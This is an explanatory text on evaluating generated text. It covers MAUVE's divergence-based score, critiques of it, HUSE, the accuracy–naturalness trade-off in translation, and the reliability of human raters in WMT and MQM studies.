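A system can fall short of this goal by writing what people would not write ("implausible text"). For the fabric prompt, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, kept repeating the sentence "I like to use a small, sharp knife" when it used greedy decoding. A system can also fail to write what people would write ("missing text"), for example if it never makes a joke.

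Reducing one error can increase the other. Plain sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it occasionally picks a very unlikely one, and the text can then drift into nonsense. Nucleus sampling prevents this by choosing only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough that their probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the fabric goes into a "box" with probability 0.5, a "drawer" with 0.3, a "basket" with 0.15 and a "canoe" with 0.05. With p = 0.9, the system keeps the first three words and never writes "canoe". This removes a lot of nonsense, but it also rules out sensible stories in which someone keeps fabric in a canoe.

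### Kullback–Leibler divergence

MAUVE measures both errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum is over all outcomes x, and the logarithm is natural. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because the formula averages over outcomes drawn from the first distribution. If P is human text and Q is machine text, KL(Q‖P) is large when the machine often produces text that people rarely write, so it measures implausible text. KL(P‖Q) is large when people often write text that the machine rarely produces, so it measures missing text.

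Nobody can calculate either number directly, because the probability that people will write a given text is unknown and there are too many possible texts to add up. KL(P‖Q) is also infinite if the machine can never produce a text that people do write, because Q(x) is then 0. Nearly every system that uses nucleus sampling would therefore get the same infinitely bad score. MAUVE deals with the first problem by sorting texts into clusters, and with the second by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two.

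### From two collections to one score

With the default settings of Pillutla and colleagues, the calculation has six steps.

1. Collect 5,000 human texts, and have the system write 5,000 texts from the same prompts.
2. Run a language model, GPT-2 Large, over every text and keep its vector for the last token, which serves as a summary of the whole text.
3. Pool all 10,000 vectors, compress them and sort them into 500 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
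4. Count what share of the human texts and what share of the machine texts falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q, with 500 bins each.
5. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and calculate KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R).
6. Turn each pair of divergences into a point with the coordinates e^(−c × KL(Q‖R)) and e^(−c × KL(P‖R)), where c = 5. The points form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

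Once the vectors are available, the rest takes one to three minutes on a single processor core.

The clusters have some recognisable meaning. In a test on news articles, Pillutla and colleagues looked at the 21 clusters that contained at least 20 texts. One contained only articles in the style of three Australian newspapers, and another only articles in the style of three investment websites, although the clustering had no information about where an article came from.

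A case with two bins shows the arithmetic. Suppose half of the human stories are about families and half are about crime, so P = (0.5, 0.5), while the machine writes about families nine times out of ten, so Q = (0.9, 0.1). The equal mixture, with λ = 0.5, is R = (0.7, 0.3). Then

KL(P‖R) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

KL(Q‖R) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

The corresponding point on the curve is (e^(−0.58), e^(−0.44)), or about (0.56, 0.65). Other mixtures give other points.

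| λ | Mixture R | KL(Q‖R) | KL(P‖R) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.037 | 0.223 | (0.83, 0.33) |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.116 | 0.087 | (0.56, 0.65) |
| 0.75 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.226 | 0.020 | (0.32, 0.90) |

The area under the curve is about 0.67. If the machine wrote about crime as often as people do, both divergences would be 0 for every mixture, every point would be (1, 1), and the area would be 1, the highest possible score. If it never wrote about crime, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite, but the divergence from the equal mixture would be only 0.14, so MAUVE could still compare the machine with other systems.

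The constant c sets the scale. With c = 1, the middle point would be (0.89, 0.92) and the score would be much closer to 1. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it gives readable scores for both good and bad systems. A different value would not change which of two systems scores higher unless their curves cross.

The score stays the same if the two collections swap places. A machine that divided its stories evenly would also get 0.67 if people wrote about families nine times out of ten. The curve is therefore needed to show which error a system makes. For the smallest version of Grover, a language model that writes news articles, plain and nucleus sampling had nearly the same MAUVE score (0.700 and 0.701). Their curves showed that plain sampling produced slightly more implausible text and that nucleus sampling left out more of what people write.

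### Agreement with human raters

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on four sizes of GPT-2, each with both plain and nucleus sampling. They showed 214 crowdworkers pairs of continuations of the same prompt and asked which was more interesting, which made more sense, and which a person was more likely to have written. Human text was a ninth source, which made 36 possible pairs of sources, and each pair received 90 ratings.

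To turn these choices into a ranking, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every source i a score wᵢ such that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wᵢ − wⱼ)/100))

The table shows the scores for the question about human authorship, next to MAUVE.

| Source | Human raters' score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 47.3 | – |
| XL, nucleus sampling | 15.7 | 0.940 |
| Large, nucleus sampling | 12.6 | 0.936 |
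| XL, plain sampling | 9.0 | 0.882 |
| Medium, nucleus sampling | −3.4 | 0.915 |
| Large, plain sampling | −6.9 | 0.845 |
| Small, nucleus sampling | −15.8 | 0.878 |
| Small, plain sampling | −27.5 | 0.589 |
| Medium, plain sampling | −30.8 | 0.373 |

By the formula, the gap of 31.6 points between human text and the best system means a rater has a 58% chance of picking the human text, so even the raters could only just tell the two apart.

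MAUVE ranks the eight systems in the same order as the raters, except that two pairs of adjacent systems are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/504 = 0.95. In both swaps, MAUVE puts a smaller model with nucleus sampling above a larger one with plain sampling. MAUVE also agrees with the raters' surprising preference for the small model over the medium one when both use plain sampling.

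MAUVE's correlation with the raters' judgements was 0.81 for the question about interest and 0.86 for the one about sense. It led the other automatic measures on all three questions, but eight systems from one model family are a weak basis for ranking measures. The Zipf coefficient reached 0.83 on human authorship, even though it describes only how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones, and shuffling the words of every text would not change it. The raters read at most 256 tokens of each continuation, while the MAUVE scores come from texts of up to 1,024. For each model, Pillutla and colleagues used the value of p that gave the highest MAUVE score, which may have made nucleus sampling look slightly better.

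MAUVE scores vary from run to run because both the sampling of texts and the clustering are partly random. To account for this, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in the later paper *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, moved every system's score up or down by one standard deviation, in whichever combination gave the lowest correlation with the raters. In this worst case, MAUVE's correlation with the raters' judgements of human authorship was 0.86, compared with 0.81 for generation perplexity, a common alternative. In the first paper, the figures were 0.95 for MAUVE and 0.81 for perplexity.

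### Decoding methods and text length

Generation perplexity is calculated from the probability a separate language model assigns to each token of a text. More predictable text has lower perplexity, and developers aim to match the level of human writing, which was 12.6 in the web-text experiments. With the XL model, nucleus sampling came close at 14.1, while plain sampling scored 31.9 and greedy decoding 1.3. Greedy decoding repeated sentences endlessly, but its perplexity was still closer to the human level than that of plain sampling. MAUVE ranked plain sampling higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.02 for greedy decoding.

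Perplexity is also easy to game. Pillutla and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad decoder that starts each text with random tokens and then chooses the rest to match the overall perplexity of human text. The perplexity almost matched, but the output was gibberish, and MAUVE scored it at 0.06.

The longer paper tests beam search, which keeps several promising beginnings of a text and extends the most probable ones. Like greedy decoding, it tends to produce repetitive text. With the small GPT-2 model, it scored 0.04. A rule against repeating any run of four tokens raised the score to 0.44, still below the 0.66 for plain sampling.

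MAUVE also fell steadily as the texts got longer. Pillutla and colleagues count this in its favour because earlier research had found that such models go off topic. The Fréchet distance, a standard measure for generated images, improved with length. No raters judged these texts at different lengths, so this test checks MAUVE against an expectation about the models rather than human judgement.

The researchers also compared MAUVE with classifiers instead of human judges. They trained the classifiers to tell machine text from human text in news and stories, assuming that better text is harder to detect. The ranking by MAUVE had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by detection accuracy for news and 0.89 for stories. A classifier is trained to use any difference between the two collections, and MAUVE measures something close to that, so these correlations are better evidence that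 the calculation works than that readers would agree with it.

### Divergence, clusters or embeddings

Pillutla and colleagues first credited MAUVE's success to the curve, which takes in both kinds of error at many mixtures. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, disputed this. Their starting point is that MAUVE never measures the divergence between the texts themselves, only between the clusters. For any clustering,

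KL between texts = KL between clusters + average KL within clusters

The last term is never negative, so the clusters can only understate the difference. In the two-bin example, suppose the machine divides its stories evenly between families and crime, as people do, but always uses the same crime plot. The divergence between the clusters is then 0 and MAUVE is 1, although anyone who read a few of the stories would notice the repetition.

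Pimentel and colleagues then checked how much the clusters leave out. They estimated the probability of GPT-2's texts with a simple model of five-word sequences and with the clusters, and compared both estimates with the probabilities GPT-2 itself had assigned. The word-sequence estimates correlated strongly with GPT-2's own, while the cluster estimates correlated negatively. The clusters are thus a poor approximation of the distribution that MAUVE is supposed to compare.

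Yet all five divergences that Pimentel and colleagues tested on the same eight systems correlated more strongly with the same human ratings when calculated with clusters instead of word sequences. Two older and simpler divergences, KL(Q‖P) alone and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, even did slightly better than MAUVE's area. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two KL divergences at the equal mixture (0.10 in the two-bin example). Pimentel and colleagues concluded that MAUVE "was right for the wrong reasons".

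The longer paper largely supports their claim about the divergence. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced the area with other summaries of the curve, or used other divergences, the ranking of the systems barely changed. One alternative, which averages over all the mixtures instead of taking an area, agreed better with the raters in the worst case (0.93 against 0.86).

They disagree about the clusters. They replaced the clustering with other ways of comparing the vectors, such as counting how many of each text's nearest neighbours are human-written. With suitable settings, every method they tried reached at least 0.86 in the worst case, as good as the clusters. A second experiment showed that the vectors were what mattered.

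| Text representation | Worst-case correlation with raters |
|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 Large vectors | 0.86 |
| Shared three-token sequences | 0.50 |
| Model probabilities, without vectors | 0.37 |
| Shared subsequences with gaps | 0.29 |

Pimentel and colleagues compared clusters of vectors with word sequences, so they changed the vectors and the clustering at the same time. The later experiments changed one at a time, so they are better evidence on this point. Clustering remains the default because it is fast and needs little tuning.

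However, the top row of the table also weakens the case for MAUVE. GloVe gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, and averaging the vectors ignores word order. This version of MAUVE therefore cannot distinguish a story from the same words in random order, yet it matched the raters at least as well as the standard version. The eight GPT-2 systems evidently differ in ways that vocabulary alone reveals, so a high correlation over them does not show that a measure can detect incoherence.

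### Errors that MAUVE misses

A more direct test is to damage human text and see whether the score falls. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, using 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each. They used half as the human collection and replaced ten consecutive tokens in each paragraph of the other half with random ones. The table shows the scores with vectors from GPT-2 Large, the default, and from RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT.

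| Ten random tokens | GPT-2 vectors | RoBERTa vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| At the start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| In the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| At the end | 0.005 | 0.036 |

With the default vectors, gibberish at the start of every paragraph made almost no difference to the score, probably because step 2 of the calculation uses only the vector of the last token. He and colleagues found that GPT-2 builds that vector mostly from the tokens just before it. RoBERTa, by contrast, draws on important tokens anywhere in the text.

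MAUVE can also give oddly low scores. When the last ten of each paragraph's 256 tokens were bad, the score was 0.005, lower than the 0.02 for greedy decoding with the XL model. MAUVE measures how easy the two collections are to tell apart, and a small flaw that occurs in every text can make them as easy to distinguish as a serious one. A reader would probably grade the damaged paragraphs less harshly.

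He and colleagues also swapped sentences within each paragraph, leaving the last one in place. MAUVE's score should fall steadily as the number of swaps grows. It did with vectors from ELECTRA, a network trained to spot words that another network has replaced, but not with vectors from GPT-2 or RoBERTa. In their tests, MAUVE also agreed best with human ratings when it used ELECTRA's vectors. But these vectors made it very sensitive to minor faults such as missing prepositions, so He and colleagues think this version needs further calibration.

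Pimentel and colleagues ran similar tests on 5,000 human-written web texts, again comparing one half with a damaged version of the other. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect on the divergences between clusters. Human text without articles was closer to normal human text than GPT-2 XL's grammatical output was, by every divergence they tested. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect, and shuffling the words had a very large one. Exchanging the first halves of different texts also increased the divergence, so the vectors reflect some kinds of incoherence, though not the reordered sentences in the Wikipedia test.

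MAUVE overlooks missing articles, but whether this matters depends on the systems being evaluated. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that it may even help, because good language models rarely make such mistakes, and a measure that is insensitive to them can be more sensitive to higher-level differences. But they warn that a developer could exploit the same gap. Trained metrics have this problem with tuned translation systems, and developers already use MAUVE to choose settings such as p.

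### Embedding model, sample size and text length

The choice of embedding model seems to matter little for ranking undamaged GPT-2 output, but it can change the scores a lot. Across the four model sizes with greedy decoding, plain sampling and nucleus sampling, MAUVE with RoBERTa vectors had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the default version. Yet plain sampling from the small model scored 0.59 with GPT-2 vectors and 0.17 with RoBERTa vectors. The RoBERTa vectors also reversed the order of the small and medium models, on which raters and the default version agreed.

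GPT-2 vectors might also favour text that GPT-2 wrote, as some LLM judges favour their own output. Pillutla and colleagues tested this by scoring news articles by GPT-2 and by Grover, once with each model's vectors. Grover's articles came out closer to real news both times, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, so there was no sign of such a bias.

The number of clusters has to suit the number of texts. With very few clusters, most texts share a bin with texts from the other collection and every system scores close to 1. With more than about 2,000 clusters for 5,000 texts a side, many bins hold text from one side only and every system scores close to 0. For a close relative of MAUVE, the longer paper proves that the error grows no faster, apart from logarithmic factors, than

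√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

where k is the number of clusters and n the number of texts in each collection. The first two terms come from having too few texts per bin, and the last comes from lumping different texts together. The bound assumes a well-chosen set of bins, which k-means may not find.

Even with 500 clusters, 37% of the counts were zero for greedy decoding with the small model, compared with 2% for nucleus sampling with the XL model. The longer paper therefore adds 0.5 to every count. This changed no rankings, but it raised the score for plain sampling with the medium model from 0.37 to 0.45. MAUVE scores from different papers are thus comparable only if the papers used the same version and settings.

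Pillutla and colleagues advise researchers to use MAUVE only to compare systems, to repeat the calculation several times and to report how much the results vary. They recommend at least 1,000 texts in each collection, because smaller samples tend to give scores that are too high. They also recommend texts of at least 256 tokens, preferably 512. The 100-word summaries on which Lin tested ROUGE are too short, as are most segments in WMT's 2025 translation task.

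By 2023, researchers had used MAUVE within these limits to compare decoding methods, evaluate systems that let users control the content of a text, and check text generated under privacy guarantees. The experiments described here used GPT-2 and Grover, both from 2019, so a developer who applies MAUVE to a current model relies on premise 4, that agreement with human judgement on old systems carries over to new ones.

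In a 2022 decoding study, Su and Xu found that contrastive search, which picks each token by a fixed rule from fewer than ten candidates, had a lower MAUVE score than nucleus sampling, although people rated its texts higher. Pillutla and colleagues think the score was low because contrastive search can rarely produce the surprising words that people sometimes use. They recommend MAUVE for developers who want to match both the quality and the variety of human writing, but advise against it where only quality matters, as in translation.

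## Rating single texts or comparing whole distributions

Suppose a story generator answers every request with the same paragraph, copied from an excellent human writer. Raters who see one story at a time will always give it top marks, and so will an LLM judge. Under premise 1, the aim is to produce text that readers judge good, one text at a time, so this system has nothing left to improve, even though anyone who asks it for a second story will find it useless.

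A divergence measure such as MAUVE easily detects this. Suppose human stories fall evenly into 500 clusters. All 5,000 copies of the paragraph land in one cluster, so the two histograms hardly overlap and the score is about 0.004. That is lower than the 0.02 for greedy decoding's repetitive output, even though every copy of the paragraph is a good text.

MAUVE would not detect a subtler version of the same fault. It uses one continuation per prompt, so a system that had memorised one good human continuation for each prompt would produce a collection much like the human sample and score close to 1, even though a user who repeated a prompt would get the same text each time. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) say in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that counting the distinct word sequences in all the outputs has the same limitation. Their measure, HUSE,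 avoids it by considering what the model could have written as well as what it did write.

### Combining ratings with model probabilities

HUSE starts from a guessing game. A judge sees one text, which has an equal chance of coming from a person or from the model, and guesses which. The ideal measure is

L* = 2 × the lowest error rate that any judge could achieve

L* is 1 if people and the model write each text equally often, since even the best judge can then only guess which of them wrote it, and 0 if their texts never overlap.

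Human raters can be far worse than the best possible judge at telling model text from human text. Suppose people write 100 different sentences equally often, the model always writes the same one of them, and half the texts come from each. A rater who doesn't know this sees an ordinary sentence every time and guesses wrong half the time, as if the model were perfect. A judge who knew which sentence the model writes would answer "machine" for that sentence and "human" for the other 99. This judge is wrong only when a person writes the model's sentence, which happens 0.5% of the time, so L*, which is twice the error rate, is 0.01.

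The best judge needs just two numbers for each text y, the probability that a person writes it and the probability that the model does. By Bayes' rule,

probability that y is human = p_human(y) / [p_human(y) + p_model(y)]

so the judge should answer "human" whenever p_human is the larger. The model itself can supply p_model. For p_human, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was, from 1 to 5, and averaged the answers. On sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence really occurred.

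To calculate HUSE, they took 100 human and 100 machine sentences and plotted each by its typicality rating and its log-probability under the model, divided by its length. A simple classifier then guessed the origin of each sentence from its 16 nearest neighbours on the plot. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a quality score, and the two together give a diversity score:

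diversity = 1 + HUSE − quality

If the model's probabilities help the classifier, they must capture a difference that raters could not see. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute that difference to a lack of variety.

They used HUSE to study temperature, a setting that developers lower to make output safer. At temperature t, the system raises each word's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two possible words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 0.88 and 0.12.

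| | Quality (ratings alone) | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, temperature 1 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Story endings, temperature 1 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Story endings copied from training data | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Judged by ratings alone, the system scores 0.92 at the lower temperature, which means raters can barely tell its headlines from human ones. But HUSE falls by half, because the system no longer produces many of the headlines that people write. When the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dismissed their president, a human headline read "NFL's Bills shake up front office". The model's headline was clumsier, but raters found the two equally typical (4.3). Only the model's probabilities showed that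 it would almost never have produced the human one.

The system in the last row is a practical example much like the repeated paragraph. It looked up the most relevant ending in its training data, so people had written all its sentences. Raters found its endings harder to tell from real ones than the neural model's, but the classifier separated them from real endings perfectly once the probabilities were added.

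Whether the lost variety matters depends on the task. A newspaper prints one headline per article, and Hashimoto and colleagues accept that some tasks need only quality. Premise 1 still holds for these tasks, but it is much less plausible for a chatbot or a story generator, which people use repeatedly. Ratings also mislead less when a system samples directly from its probabilities (temperature 1), since diversity at that setting was at least 0.91 in every task.

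HUSE never became a routine substitute for ratings, partly because of its requirements. Collecting 20 ratings for each of 200 sentences means 4,000 ratings per system. Fifty test examples were often enough, but each headline needed more than 20 raters. The developer also needs the model's probabilities, which providers of commercial models may not reveal. Pillutla and colleagues add that it is unclear how to apply HUSE to nucleus sampling, which gives many texts a probability of 0. A high score also proves little, because a judge with better information might still tell the model's text from human text.

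### Text that is better than the human sample

MAUVE has the opposite weakness to single ratings, because its highest score goes to a system that writes as people do, including when they write badly. Suppose half of the texts in the human sample are careful and half are careless, and the clusters separate the two kinds. A system that writes carefully nine times out of ten then scores 0.67, by the same arithmetic as for the stories about families and crime, and so does a system that writes carelessly nine times out of ten.

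In the GPT-2 experiments, raters put human text above every system, so a closer resemblance to it was an improvement. That would not always hold in a comparison like WMT's in 2025, where raters placed the human reference in the middle of the ranking for three language pairs.

Contrastive search shows a milder form of the conflict, since people liked it better than its MAUVE score would suggest. In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022), Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences, and found that a plot of coherence against diversity matched the raters better. Pillutla and colleagues' explanation is that contrastive search leaves out some of what people write. This can also be right, because a rater who reads single texts cannot notice the missing ones.

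A developer can avoid penalising good writing by choosing a better sample of reference texts. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the reference distribution could come from experts rather than average human text. But then someone has to decide who counts as an expert, which is a human judgement of quality made before the measurement rather than after it.

Comparing whole collections has other limits. MAUVE returns one number for thousands of texts. A user can look up which clusters contain too many machine texts, but not which sentence is wrong. MAUVE also does not check a translation against its source. If a system translated 5,000 documents perfectly and then attached every translation to the wrong source, the score would stay the same because the collection of translations would be the same. Pillutla and colleagues nevertheless described extending MAUVE to translation and summarisation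 as promising in 2021.

### MAUVE beside the measures that score single texts

| | MAUVE | BERTScore | Trained metrics | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | At least 1,000 long texts from people and 1,000 from the system | A reference for each text | Human ratings for training, then a source, a reference or both | A capable model and instructions |
| Scores one text? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
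| Detects lack of diversity? | Yes, across prompts | No | No | Not when it grades texts one at a time |
| Detects factual error? | No | Weakly, through differences from the reference | Partly, if training included similar errors | Often, if it has the source or knows the answer |
| Cost | Thousands of texts to generate and embed, then minutes of computing | Low | Low per text, after costly ratings and training | Highest per text, especially with repeated grading |
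| Typical failure | Marks down good text that differs from the human sample | Gives words with opposite meanings similar vectors | Overrates systems tuned to it, and may misjudge unfamiliar text | Favours its own output, and its scores change with the model |

Reporting MAUVE together with a measure from one of the other columns solves this only if both measures describe the same output. Of the 26 papers on text generation that Hashimoto and colleagues examined from a leading 2018 conference, 14 reported both human ratings and some measure of diversity. Where that measure was perplexity, researchers had almost always collected the ratings on text from beam search but calculated the perplexity for ordinary sampling. This made the system appear both good and varied, when users could have only one or the other, depending on the decoding method.

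### Accuracy and naturalness in translation

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that a property of the whole collection of outputs matters even in translation, where premise 1 looks safest because a reader usually wants only one good translation. Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd. One such sentence might be acceptable, but a system that always translated this way would write "female teacher" far more often than English speakers do.

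They define the two qualities separately:

accuracy = −(average of Δ over all translations)

naturalness = −D(Q, R)

Here Δ is any score for how far a translation is from its source or reference, such as negative BLEU or negative COMET. Q is the distribution of everything the system writes, R is the distribution of text in the target language, and D is a divergence between them, so naturalness is the kind of quality MAUVE tries to measure. If a system ignored its source and printed random English articles, its output would be perfectly natural even though it would be completely inaccurate as a translation.

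In the reverse case, a perfectly accurate system picks the translation with the best accuracy score for every source, and these choices determine its distribution Q. The system is perfectly natural only if Q equals R. Now suppose one perfectly accurate system translates into English from German and another from Japanese. They translate different texts and must preserve different distinctions, so their English will almost certainly differ in distribution, and R can match at most one of them. Both could be perfectly natural only if each source language had its own R. Flamich and colleagues reject this because what counts as natural English should not depend on the source language.

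They then ask how much accuracy a system must give up to be more natural. Let A(N) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach with a naturalness of at least N. Their theorem has two parts, both with short proofs.

1. A(N) never rises as N rises. A stricter requirement rules out some systems and adds none, so the best remaining system cannot be more accurate than before.
2. If D is convex in Q, as common divergences are, A(N) is concave, meaning that it bends outwards. Take one system with accuracy 90 and naturalness −40, and another with accuracy 80 and naturalness −20. A third system tosses a coin for each text to decide which of the two translates it. Its accuracy is exactly 85, and by convexity its naturalness is at least −30. The best possible system with that naturalness must do at least as well, so the curve never dips below the straight line between two of its points.

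Because the curve is concave, the last small gains in either accuracy or naturalness can require a large loss in the other. The theorem does not rule out a flat curve, so the claim that there is a trade-off depends on the earlier argument about R.

A second theorem applies if we reject that argument and let R be the distribution of human translations. Suppose half of all translators render a German word as "sofa" and half as "couch". A system that copied this split would be perfectly natural. If it also had the best possible accuracy, the two words would have to score equally well, since otherwise dropping the worse one would raise the average. But then a system that always wrote "sofa" would get the same accuracy score without matching the split. This is the same problem as with the repeated paragraph, but for a single word. Flamich and colleagues prove that, whenever a source has more than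 one possible translation, no accuracy score leads reliably to natural output. A score might do so for one mix of texts and fail after a slight change in the mix.

The empirical evidence is weaker than the proofs. Flamich and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German candidates for each English sentence in the WMT 2024 test set. They then picked the candidate with the highest weighted sum of accuracy, measured by chrF or COMET, and average log-probability under a small language model. As they shifted weight towards probability, accuracy fell along a concave curve, as predicted. However, picking the highest weighted sum from a fixed set produces a concave curve from any data, unless the same candidates are best on both measures. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy and probability sometimes favoured different candidates, but the curve's shape does not independently test the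 theorem.

They also divided the errors that human annotators had marked into accuracy and fluency errors. Better accuracy went with better fluency among weaker systems but with worse fluency among the strongest, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. This pattern is partly expected, because a system that is worse than another on both does not rank among the strongest. Unbabel's 2024 system, which Flamich and colleagues describe as clearly optimised for COMET, fits the theory well. It led the automatic ranking and had high accuracy, but its fluency suffered and people preferred other systems.

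Developers can still use a single score, but the theorem means that any such score contains a decision about how much accuracy to give up for naturalness. Shayegh and Kazemi find the same decision in how the metrics themselves are ranked. Flamich and colleagues would rather plot systems on two axes, accuracy and naturalness, and let users choose. The size of the trade-off is unknown, but they expect it to be mild between closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between German and Japanese.

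### Whether agreement with raters can justify a divergence measure

Divergence measures are meant to detect what ratings miss, but their developers use ratings to defend them. Pillutla and colleagues write that an effective metric should correlate highly with human judgements, "assuming that human evaluators represent a gold-standard". Pimentel and colleagues go further and define a measure's usefulness as its correlation with human quality scores. They argue that closeness to human text, by an arbitrary measure, does not guarantee good text, which looks like the argument that MAUVE was supposed to replace.

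One answer is that MAUVE still has to agree with human judgement. Its defenders cannot cite its correlation of 0.95 with raters over GPT-2 systems as evidence for it while dismissing its disagreement with raters on contrastive search. The correlation also doesn't support MAUVE's distinctive claim, because raters compared single continuations and so could not reward variety across texts. The eight systems used plain or nucleus sampling, and none came close to repeating one text, so a measure that ignored diversity could have matched the raters just as well.

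The other answer is that the ratings only check the calculation, and the argument for the measure doesn't depend on them. The repeated paragraph gets a low score because its histogram differs from the human one, which can be established without a survey. But MAUVE relies on approximations, including a particular network's vectors, 500 clusters and a limited sample. Developers have to test these, and can reasonably do so on systems where quality and human likeness should go together. They can also check the measure without raters. MAUVE agreed with trained classifiers, and tests on damaged text exposed faults in its default vectors. HUSE gives this answer a firmer basis, because it uses ratings only to estimate how typical a text is and takes the other half of the comparison from the model.

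The second answer is stronger. It explains why a measure can justifiably disagree with ratings of single texts, but not why a system's output should resemble human writing in the first place. Pillutla and colleagues describe that goal as a surrogate, adopted because coherence, creativity and the other qualities they wanted are hard to express mathematically. Whether it is a good surrogate depends on what people want from the system.

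Raters could help answer that question if they judged collections of texts. Hashimoto and colleagues considered showing raters several outputs at once but decided against it, partly because of the expense. A rater who had read twenty stories from each of two systems could say which system they would rather keep using. If these raters preferred the more varied system and MAUVE also ranked it higher, that would support MAUVE on the point where it differs from measures that score single texts.

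## Whether human ratings deserve to be the standard

Premise 2 is that the human ratings that researchers collect measure whether a text is good. If raters miss errors, or reward something other than quality, a metric can agree with them closely and still be wrong. WMT's ratings have had this problem. In 2020 its raters ranked a German translation written by linguists last out of ten, below seven machine systems. Professional translators later ranked the same translation above all seven.

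### Professional translators and WMT's raters

Freitag and colleagues found this reversal in their 2021 study of MQM. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked the errors in ten sets of translations, including human ones. Other professionals and a group of crowdworkers scored the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows where the human translations ranked among the ten sets (nine in WMT's ratings for Chinese to English).

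| Human translation | WMT's ratings | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The two middle columns use the same scale, so the gap between them comes mainly from who did the rating, although each translation got three professional scores and only one from the crowd. WMT used researchers and translators to rate English to German, and crowdworkers to rate Chinese to English. The crowdworkers compared each translation with a reference and never saw the source. The paraphrased German translation was deliberately free, and Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

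The choice of raters also changed how well the metrics appeared to perform. This table gives the average system-level Kendall correlation between the metrics submitted to WMT that year and each set of ratings.

| | WMT's ratings | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, machine translations only | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| English–German, with human translations | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Chinese–English, machine translations only | 0.31 | 0.44 |
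| Chinese–English, with human translations | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Among machine translations, the metrics agreed better with the professionals than with WMT's raters, and the ranking of the metrics changed completely. Most metrics agreed with MQM better than WMT's human ratings did. Adding the human translations reversed this, because the professionals ranked those at the top and the metrics did not. WMT's raters had often ranked them low too, so the metrics' agreement with WMT's ratings barely fell for German and rose for Chinese. A metric that undervalued good human translations looked acceptable as long as the raters made the same mistake. With so few systems, many of these averages could be due to chance, but the drop in agreement with MQM is large in both language pairs.

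All of this assumes that the MQM ratings are right. The best evidence for them is that a different group of professionals, using the 0–6 scale, ranked the systems in mostly the same order. But on single segments, the two groups' scores had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5.

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced, based on ratings by non-experts, that their system had matched human translators on Chinese–English news. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined the output and found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations. Part of the Chinese test material had itself been translated from English, which raised the machine's scores. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better, even in Microsoft's own ratings.

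Even qualified raters may be unreliable if they have to hurry. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators re-evaluate about 500 English segments from WMT's 2024 test, each in eight Russian versions: the human reference and the seven best machine translations. The translators had no time limit, and they graded each error's severity from 1 to 5 and scored accuracy and fluency separately. A second group of in-house annotators, who were fluent but did not need a translation degree, used ESA.

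| | WMT's ESA ratings | In-house ESA ratings | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
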